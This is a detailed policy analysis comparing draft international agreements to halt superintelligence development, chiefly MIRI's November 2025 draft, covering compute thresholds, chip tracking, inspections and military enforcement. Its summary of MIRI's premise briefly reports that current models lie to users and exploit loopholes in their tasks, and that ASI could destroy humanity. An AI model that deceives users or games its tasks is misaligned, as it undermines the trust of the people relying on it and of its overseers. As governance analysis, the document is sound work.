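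Aguirre sees the caps as a way to buy time until governments regulate by risk or capability, which he expects they may eventually have to do. He cites research in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and says that if this held for the most capable systems, a limit on computation would not be useful for very long. Faster chips would also bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules. By his rough count, reaching the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s takes 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

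Keeping the training cap as strict as it was in March 2025 would have required lowering it to 5 × 10^26 FLOP by December of that year, at the same 2.5-fold rate. xAI used that much compute to train Grok 4. Any further cut would have put Grok 4, which was already on sale, above the limit, and Aguirre has no transition rule for such models.

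## MIRI's draft agreement: what it would forbid

MIRI's draft agreement would cap training compute below the level used for dozens of known models, whereas Aguirre's cap is above them all. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of the institute's Technical Governance Team, wrote the draft, released on 18 November 2025. Each of its fifteen articles has notes on the reasoning behind it and on older treaties with similar provisions. They offer the draft as an example and expect that governments would in practice spread its contents over several agreements.

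The draft came out two months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and starts from that book's thesis that building ASI "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Nobody can edit a trained model's parameters to give it a chosen goal, or predict with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only when a system is too capable for people to recover from a failure.

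MIRI argues that governments need not accept its whole thesis, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify the agreement. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that believed the 10 per cent figure might still prefer licensing to a ban. MIRI answers that licensing works only if somebody can tell a safe design from a dangerous one, and that regulators know no more about this than the companies do. Anyone who thinks a competent regulator could tell the difference will find ControlAI's licences or Aguirre's tiers more attractive than this draft.

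### What counts as building superintelligence

Under Article I, states would promise not to develop or deploy ASI, or seek to, and to stop everyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows which step would produce it, they would also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The equivalent article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only obliges nuclear powers not to hand over weapons or help others to get them. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger promise because they think developing ASI even once, anywhere, could be fatal.

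Article II defines ASI as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not apply this test to a model that does not exist yet, and testing an existing model would be dangerous. So if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the draft requires the parties to assume that it was trying to build ASI. This rule would cover a company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and no exemption, whatever its intent. Miotti and Wasil proposed banning human-level AI without providing any way to recognise it, whereas MIRI's draft uses FLOP limits for that purpose.

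The draft defines AI very broadly. The drafters concede that the definition may be too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition, but they chose it because a ban on machine learning alone would reward anyone who found another route to ASI.

Under MIRI's draft, a developer must count its operations both as 16-bit equivalents and as the number it actually performed in whatever format it used, then report the higher figure. On the usual conversion, a 32-bit operation counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations doesn't reduce the count. This avoids the gap in Miotti and Wasil's definition, which mentions only 32-bit operations.

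"Training run" covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good settings. The definitions do not specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could train for 9 × 10^21 FLOP, stop, and resume repeatedly, keeping each run below the level that requires permission. A sentence in an annex could close this gap.

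### What a developer could train

Article IV divides training into bands. The examples in the table use the compute estimates given earlier for each model.

| Training compute | Rule | Models of that scale |
|---|---|---|
| below 10^22 FLOP | no approval or monitoring | GPT-2, AlphaFold |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | approval beforehand, monitoring throughout, approved techniques only | GPT-3 |
| above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited unless exempted | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Grok 4 |
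| post-training above 10^23 FLOP | prohibited unless exempted | |

A group of hospitals that wanted to train a model the size of GPT-3 on medical records would have to disclose all its training code, all its data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the agreement's technical body. Officials could read the records on site, under supervision and with a log of who viewed what, but could not take copies. If the hospitals did not allow sufficient access, the body could reject the run.

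Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either could withhold approval or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. The hospitals could make small changes to the procedure without stopping if the body had approved them in advance.

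A run in this band may use only techniques on an approved list. The list would cover nearly everything involved in making a model, such as its architecture, how the developer selects or generates data, and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It would not cover prompting, because prompting does not change the parameters. The list would keep new methods out of medium-sized models. It would also help inspectors, since an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

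The version of Article IV on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same thresholds but is more lenient about approval. It has no list of techniques, and the developer may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period any number of times, though a government can appeal against excessive delay. Under the November text, a lack of response does not count as approval, so a Chinese inspector could block an American application by never acting on it.

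The technical body could exempt the same kinds of work as in the website's version, such as medical technology, if its director judged them safe. It would not need a two-thirds vote, but either great power could veto the decision. An exempt run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or get a presumption of approval in the middle band. The hospitals would probably qualify, but the draft gives no criteria for "safe" beyond the director's judgement, and their model might be a general language model trained on many medical records.

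### Why the line for declaring chips is 16 H100s

The limits can't be enforced unless officials know where the chips are, so the draft agreement requires states to move every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s into declared and monitored facilities. The drafters calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two main thresholds.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
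|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed. In the 16-bit format, also at half speed, every figure would double.

The owner of 16 undeclared chips could therefore reach the middle band in about a week without anyone knowing. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. They want to prevent a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, which would take two years on 16 chips, long enough to make it impractical. A lower chip threshold would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. They mention lowering it to 8 H100s as a possible later revision.

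Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists could afford. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Such a laboratory could keep a cluster of up to 16 chips, but it would have to declare a larger one and probably move it to a monitored facility, where it could still use the chips remotely. ControlAI's compute licence, by comparison, starts at around 100 H100s.

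Developers could try to evade the rule by spreading chips over many small sites. For example, 63 sites with 16 H100s each have about a thousand chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days if they trained together. To prevent this, the draft also counts chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they are networked to share the same work. Inspectors can measure a cable's speed, but they would find it much harder to detect shared work between distant buildings. The draft would also restrict research into methods for training across scattered sites. Some of that research is already public, including DeepMind's work on training with little bandwidth.

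### Models that already exist

Owners of existing models could keep running them, however much compute went into their training. The drafters counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these can be downloaded, so nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments cannot stop people from using downloadable models but can stop large modifications, since those take many chips. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would therefore count as post-training, which would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

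Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have banned possession of any of these models. The newer rule is far easier to obey, and companies could keep offering services such as ChatGPT on the versions they already had. The argument about released parameters does not apply to closed models like Grok 4, since xAI could delete its copies. The drafters let those models stay in use because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI and judged, in August 2025, that running it did not obviously help anyone build ASI.

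The effect of the 10^23 FLOP limit depends on the size of the original model. Heim and Koessler put ordinary fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of a model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 that is about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would be legal with approval. For GPT-4 it is 2 × 10^23, twice the limit, and for Grok 4 it is fifty times the limit. Routine updates of the largest models would have to use much less compute.

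The limit might also stop developers from repeating some of the advances of 2025. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 leaves roughly 6 × 10^23 for the conversion, about six times what the agreement would allow. This figure is very uncertain because it is a small difference between two rough estimates. If either estimate is off by about 15 per cent, the conversion could fall under the limit.

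Because the exemption depends on when the agreement enters into force, companies would have an incentive to finish large training runs while governments negotiate. A company could use the result of a 10^27 FLOP run indefinitely, but only if the run finished before that date. Finance ministries avoid this sort of rush by backdating a tax change to the day they announce it. The drafters could similarly set an earlier cut-off date, though they would have to persuade the companies' governments to accept it.

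MIRI has a more serious reason to want an early start. If somebody trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, a treaty that leaves existing models alone will no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to control inference, which would mean finding out what a model is being asked to do. That is much more invasive than finding out whether a new model is in training. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research. MIRI's judgement that existing models were safe to run covered the models of August 2025, and governments would have to repeat it for whatever models existed when they signed.

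### Why the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training, so they limit training compute instead. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, and because a low limit leaves some room for algorithms to improve. They also set it low because they think a limit that is too high is far worse than one that is too low.

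MIRI describes the limit as "slightly below" the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, and gives as its example DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the limit. The largest training runs used far more. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 500 times the limit. A developer obeying the ban could get reasonably close to an efficient open model of early 2025, but could not do a training run as large as Grok 4's.

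The choice of comparison also matters for the safety argument. By the summer of 2025 the world had some experience with models hundreds of times above the line, which would support a higher limit if such experience shows that a scale is safe. The main justification for the lower figure is that better algorithms will allow developers to achieve more with the same number of FLOP by the time a treaty starts. A reader who expects governments to restrain research, as the draft requires, might reasonably ask for a higher line.

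States have accepted limits below their existing level before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, which the text listed by name. The AI draft would not require anyone to scrap a model, but it is stricter in another respect, because the naval treaty let a navy at its limit replace an old ship with a better-designed one.

The drafters included specific numbers to make the proposal concrete, but they admit that negotiators should treat many of them "only as guesses". In a real agreement the figures might sit in separate documents, as the details of nuclear inspections do, and the technical body could propose changes as it learned more from testing the models it had allowed. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes the thresholds a weaker commitment than they appear. A state that ratified a ban at 10^24 could become subject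 to one at 10^23 without ratifying the change, if the powers in charge did not object.

### Restrictions on research

Article VIII goes beyond anything in the earlier drafts. It would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or sharply cut the compute it needs;
- ways of training across scattered sites, or of evading the thresholds;
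- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would class each project as either banned or controlled, meaning that officials monitor and review it. States would have to stop banned research at home and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

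Scher and colleagues justify these restrictions by arguing that a limit on compute alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. They divide the danger into three parts, of which ordinary algorithmic progress is the most predictable. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. On that trend, the threshold for declaring a cluster would have to drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. After that, governments would have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters regard as morally undesirable even if it proved possible.

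MIRI is more worried about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency, because they would come with little warning. According to an estimate it cites, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. Its remaining concern is that some approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far fewer chips, in which case counting chips would no longer be the right way to monitor AI development.

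MIRI calls the research restrictions controversial and writes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It hopes to spare other fields almost entirely but accepts that the rules may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The rules would most directly affect researchers at the leading companies, whom MIRI estimates at roughly 5,000. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them would have to check whether their projects were still legal. If officials banned work on chip designs outright, Nvidia could keep making its current chips but could not develop better ones.

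The main harm would be to people who never hear of the rules, because they would go without the benefits of better general-purpose AI. Nobody can calculate that loss, but it might be small over two years and very large over thirty. Some of the lost improvements would be in ordinary usefulness and have nothing to do with superintelligence.

Officials would also struggle to separate a specific application from a general advance. The transformer's inventors introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, which looks like the kind of specific application that the article protects. Approving it would have let through one of the decade's most consequential algorithms, but blocking everything that might turn out to be general would also stop a great deal of medical and scientific work.

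The drafters cite as precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The government sued The Progressive in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The drafters also recognise a practical limit to the comparison. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government programme, while the methods for training large models are in published papers and known to people at dozens of companies.

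They find a more hopeful example in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so ending the funding and publication of dangerous work would discourage a lot of it. That is plausible for academics, but a company with billions of dollars at stake can fund its own research and doesn't need to publish it.

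### What would end the halt

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows for a long one, which governments could shorten if alignment turned out to be easier. They would not rely on AI to speed up alignment research, because an early system might not be good enough to solve the problem and a more capable one might itself be dangerous.

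They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years;
- established agreement that its methods would work on ASI;
- strong controls against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single development project, monitored by the whole world, that proceeds cautiously.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment, concentrated power or international stability. The conditions overlap with those in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the drafters cite as a call for this kind of agreement, but their list omits the statement's condition of strong public support. The monitored project resembles MAGIC, except that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to open that laboratory at the start, while this project would come at the end.

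The hardest condition to meet is agreement that the methods would work on ASI, because researchers could not test them on a system the treaty forbids anyone to build. They could collect evidence from weaker models, including those already in use, but the drafters argue that the worst problems appear only in stronger ones. A committee might therefore never find the evidence sufficient, or it might disregard that argument and lift the halt based on results from models that were never dangerous.

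The drafters also foresee that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds ASI during the halt against the risk of ending the halt and building it themselves. In that case, governments would abandon the restrictions because they no longer trusted them, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

These conditions appear in the drafters' explanation, not in the articles. Under the articles, the halt ends when the members of the governing council agree to amend the text. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in force after the other had decided it was safe to lift it.

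## MIRI's draft agreement: who would run it and how it would be enforced

The United States and China would also run the agreement while the halt lasted, as the only initial members of the Executive Council created by Article III. The council would decide by consensus when setting policy, adopting the budget, appointing the head of the technical body and approving inspections of suspected sites. Scher and colleagues expect other states with power or leverage over AI development to join eventually. They start with these two because no agreement could work without both, and because rules can change faster when fewer governments have to consent.

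The Coalition Technical Body would register chips, monitor how owners use them and classify research. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Either council member could veto the body's decisions, but if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could act alone and immediately change the FLOP limits, the size at which owners must declare a cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

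A single veto could therefore freeze the thresholds. Suppose the ban stayed at 10^24 FLOP for three years while algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate the drafters cite. A legal training run could then achieve as much as a 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP run does today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. The research restrictions should slow algorithmic progress, but officials would most need the power to lower the limit if those restrictions failed. The thirty-day power helps little because a developer could wait for the order to expire.

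The drafters see consensus as a way to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models, so a government that wanted weaker rules could get them by vetoing every attempt to tighten the limits.

### Two versions of the same plan

The council of two replaced a more conventional design. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15. Most decisions would need a simple majority. The council would need a two-thirds vote only to appoint or recall the Director-General and to exempt projects from the training limits.

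| | Treaty on the book's website | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 5 permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 elected states | United States and China, possibly others later |
| Ordinary decisions | majority, no vetoes | consensus |
| Amendments | any state can block them | binding once the council agrees |
| Other states' say | yearly conference, one vote each | recommendations, and a review conference every three years |
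| Inspectors and interviewers | agency staff | mostly American and Chinese officials |
| Details of declared training runs | confidential unless the agency finds a violation | shared with the United States and China |
| Budget | all members pay | council members pay |
| Restricted research | any improvement in frontier methods, and all work on AI beyond machine learning | work that materially advances towards ASI or weakens verification |

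Scher and colleagues say they wanted to centralise only the functions that need it, so that each great power could check the other with its own intelligence services, which it trusts more than an international agency, and give up as little autonomy as possible. The two powers would probably accept this design more easily than the earlier council of 15, in which eight votes could have approved an inspection in Texas or Inner Mongolia over the host's objection. The change of name from "treaty" to "agreement" is mostly rhetorical.

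Under the November text, countries other than the United States and China would lose influence, since those two could amend the agreement for all members without any other state ratifying the change. A government that disliked the result could recommend a different one, which the council need not adopt, or leave and surrender its large AI clusters. Yet the scheme depends on some of these governments, including the Netherlands, home to ASML, and South Korea, whose companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The drafters reply that the council reflects existing power, that states can negotiate for seats, and that militarily or economically strong countries will join only if it serves their interests. South Korea could bargain on those terms, but a country like Kenya would have little to bargain with.

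Both versions remained in circulation in 2026. In May, MIRI still presented the November text as its example agreement, and in July the proceedings of an AI safety conference published the paper by Scher and colleagues, whose abstract still concedes that the political will does not exist. In June, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, still introduced the other text as a preliminary draft and a starting point by people who are not policy experts. MIRI wrote that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, but legislators would find different councils depending on which text they read, with 15 members in the book's draft and two in the institute's research.

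### Finding the chips

Under Article V, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, register it and bring it into a monitored facility. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections, and states would update it every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

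Large data centres could stay privately owned and in their current locations, with inspectors and security equipment added. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could rely on its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

MIRI's appendix on consolidation starts with the largest sites. The last column of the table below gives MIRI's estimate of how long a cluster at the lower end of each band would need to break the training ban.

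| Deadline | Clusters that officials should have found | Time for the smallest to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| day 1 | above 10,000 H100s | 28 hours |
| day 10 | above 1,000 | 12 days |
| day 100 | above 100 | 117 days |
| year 2 | above 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls shortly before the smallest cluster in the band could finish a forbidden run, but larger clusters are faster. Officials might not find a site with 5,000 H100s until day 10, and by then it could have completed four runs of 10^24 FLOP. The drafters expect governments to track clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement starts, which would mostly solve this problem. The appendix also allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, but Article V requires states to consolidate all of them within 120 days, so a state that followed the appendix would be in breach for most of the two years.

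Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. At 700 watts per H100, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, and the power lines are visible from space. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that none had been converted into data centres. Sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, so to find clusters of that size, police would need sales records, interviews with technicians, offers to buy the chips, and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1% of those were in a single hidden site, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours to 12 days.

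Once the chips are in a monitored facility, inspectors would have to distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. They could watch power use, install cameras, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference, although DeepMind's low-bandwidth training methods weaken this test. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The IAEA does similar work with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, but a nuclear seal only has to show that nobody has moved the material, while these inspectors would have to understand what a machine in constant use is doing.

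Military and intelligence sites could have lighter inspections, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Armed forces would be unlikely to agree to the plan otherwise, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites. The draft's only stated concern is that other members might find the difference in treatment unfair.

### New chips and the states that stay out

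Officials would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making them. The drafters cite as precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors wait outside former missile plants for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying departing vehicles. Chips would be harder to catch this way, because an H100 fits in a suitcase while a missile needs a large vehicle. The council could also limit yearly chip production so that no member had enough chips for a quick breakout, meaning an attempt to build ASI before others can stop it.

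Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, because a country could join, build up an industry and then leave. The technical body would normally refuse sales of either to non-members. Members would also need its authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. This would give the coalition far more leverage than an embargo on AI chips alone, because a country with no interest in AI might still join to keep its supply of ordinary electronics.

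The draft makes legal access to chips the main reward for joining. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states through the cloud, though the drafters mention cutting off that access as a further step. They think an American and Chinese coalition would attract nearly everyone else. They estimate that if it did not, the next closest country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up with the two leaders.

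Taiwan's participation matters because TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan is harder to include, however, since China does not accept that it is a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent and would encourage a similar declaration and similar inspections for the AI agreement.

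MIRI's draft agreement would give Beijing a veto over the inspecting body, which the nuclear arrangement does not. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned at TSMC's factories to both council members. China could also block sales of new manufacturing equipment to Taiwan if the council treated Taiwan as a member. If the council treated it as an outsider, the technical body would normally refuse those sales unless Taiwan got a written exception, which China would have to agree to.

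### Catching a secret project

The technical body would have no intelligence service of its own. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort based on their existing intelligence services, and the technical body would share all its information with both. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, or to hide things from them. The draft takes this promise from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Members could also spy on non-members but would not have to.

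American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The version on MIRI's website would also track researchers' whereabouts. The drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar centre would matter here because the agreement would put many well-paid researchers out of work. An interviewee's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, which would make it harder for a Chinese or American scientist to reveal a government project.

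The draft protects whistleblowers more strongly than Miotti and Wasil's treaty does. Members would have to ban retaliation against informants and their families and offer them asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. The drafters note that the nuclear treaty has no such protection. But the technical body would have to hide informants' identities while withholding no information from the United States and China, so China could receive an engineer's report about a secret Chinese project. Negotiators could fix this by letting the body withhold informants' identities, though a detailed report can reveal its author without a name.

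Monitoring this extensive could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. This comparison is weaker than their argument from the risk of extinction, because they also believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment. On that view, a superintelligence is unlikely to end up obeying a small group, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the agreement did.

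### Inspections that the suspect can block

Any member could request a challenge inspection. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would approve the inspectors.

MIRI's November draft bases its inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if the whole council agrees, so China and the United States would each have to approve any inspection on their own territory. The procedure could work against other countries, but neither power could use it to force an inspection of the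 other's sites, where most frontier training happens. A refusal would at least be informative, and might lead the other government to assume the worst.

A member could also raise a concern through the dispute procedure. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the chemical weapons treaty. In five days a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would be a serious violation but, judging by GPT-4, not a catastrophe. If the dispute continued, the council could order more monitoring, demand that a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. These decisions would also need consensus, so neither founding member could be penalised without its consent.

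### Protective Actions and the risk of war

The main remedy that needs no one's consent is force. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is about to build ASI or is already working towards it could take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and could be taken against members or non-members. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action would have to be proportionate and end once the threat was gone, and it could not be used to annex territory or change a government. The acting state would publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping.

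Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with former enemies who allied against an urgent common threat. Most arms-control treaties leave the use of force implicit. Scher and colleagues made it explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written rule can also set limits. They argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says.

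The state taking action would judge its own evidence. The council would review the action afterwards, but it would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. An American president who signed would be promising to accept a Chinese strike on the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis if China had credible evidence of forbidden training there. It is hard to imagine a president keeping that promise or a Chinese leader relying on it.

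States outside the agreement would have made no such promise. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments would reject the draft's claim that the speed of the threat justifies striking first.

MIRI's precedents are the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. After North Korea tested one in 2006, the Security Council responded with sanctions. If Russia or India stayed out of the agreement and built a large training site, the coalition would face the same danger of nuclear escalation as in Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal.

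The drafters argue that force must remain available as a last resort, because some governments may wrongly believe that ASI would benefit them and ignore milder pressure. They expect leaders who understood the threat to accept limited strikes. That expectation depends on both sides sharing this understanding, because a government convinced that its project was safe would treat a strike as an ordinary attack.

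Consolidating chips would make strikes easier. The drafters count this as a benefit because a state that expects to lose its data centres has less reason to cheat. They considered keeping these sites away from cities but decided against it because officials could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the world's AI chips. A rogue state would then have to build the necessary industry first, which might take a decade or more, whereas with data centres already running it would need only days or weeks. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that verification and a willingness to act would be enough. Keeping the chips makes the agreement much less costly in peacetime, but it leaves governments very little time to find out what is happening before deciding whether to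 attack.

### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice on the same grounds as under the NPT. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip line. It could still be a target of Protective Actions after it left. Scher and colleagues say they know of no earlier treaty with exit terms like these, which they proposed to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT.

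The draft would require a withdrawing country to send its chips to places approved by a council whose only founding members are the United States and China. This rule is enforceable against a small country, but a great power would more likely stop complying without formally leaving. The draft does not settle whether a departing member keeps its veto during the withdrawal year, so if the United States withdrew, either it could block the transfer of its own chips or China could decide where they went. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States accused Russia of cheating for years before withdrawing in 2019.

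The drafters suggest stronger options that they left out of the text. Each power could install a switch in the other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips, or both could put their main sites in third countries that could seize them. New chips could also require renewed licences from several governments. A switch would be quicker and less violent than an airstrike, but an adversary who learned to trigger it could shut down a country's AI services at any time.

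### The staged path in Appendix C

The institutions described so far appear only in the fourth stage of a six-stage path. Scher and colleagues call this path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and base it on how earlier arms-control agreements developed.

1. **Confidence-building.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries start tracking chips, share limited data and fund research on verification.
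2. **Disclosure.** Officials set up secure channels and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including what the systems can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are. Model parameters stay secret. Each side warns the other before very large training runs, and other countries begin to make voluntary disclosures.
3. **Negotiated limits.** The two powers lead talks on the training ban, chip consolidation and research restrictions, and test ways of verifying how owners use chips.
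4. **The full agreement.** All the articles take effect.
5. **Research during the halt.** Governments direct money and talent towards alignment and towards preventing mass unemployment, misuse and extreme concentrations of power.
6. **Superintelligence.** Once those problems are solved, the world builds ASI under continued supervision.

The path has no dates and no test for moving from one stage to the next. Developers could still train at any scale during the first two stages, and the drafters warn that delay spreads chips more widely and gives governments time to build secret sites. On the book's website, MIRI advises against smaller steps that would postpone a shutdown of AI research and development, because the situation is already "clearly out-of-hand". The November paper is more open to such steps, on the grounds that governments can begin cooperating before they are willing to accept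 a ban.

In the early stages, inspectors could also test their methods and officials could locate the largest clusters, both of which must be done before the agreement takes effect.

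## The drafts side by side: how strict each one is

MIRI's draft has the most detailed rules of any treaty text described so far, but it is the strictest on only some points. The table compares it with nine other plans published between 2023 and 2025, leaving out Yudkowsky's essay and the 2023 open letter because they give no figures. Thresholds are in FLOP of training compute unless the cell gives another unit. A dash means that the plan sets no rule, except for TAISC and *A Narrow Path*, where it means only that published summaries show none.

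| Draft | Oversight starts | Ban starts | Laboratory exempt? | Existing models | Limits on running models or on research | Who can change the numbers | Who has to join | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | 10^24 (example) | no ban | no | — | — | regulators | a handful of major states | no halt |
| TAISC (Bilge), 2023 | — | 10^23 | yes, up to 2.5 × 10^25 | — | — | — | — | — |
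| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues), 2023 | lower threshold, no figure | 10^24 | yes, with no FLOP limit | — | laboratory vets its research before sharing it | MAGIC | the United States and a few others at first | until experts are confident of safety |
| Miotti and Wasil, November 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | no | possession and use banned | no use of models above 10^24 | yearly conference, later an agency | any two states | until an agency has compelling evidence of safety |
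| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | "manageable" risk | "tolerable" risk | yes, below "unacceptable" risk | — | — | political council and scientific commission | — | until better safety measures exist |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's briefs, 2024–25 | 10^25, or 10^17 FLOP/s for a site | 10^27 in the plan, no figure in the briefs | has a laboratory, exemption unclear | regulator can shut them down | 10^19 FLOP/s in the plan; no AI that improves AI | national safety boards | — | 20 years |
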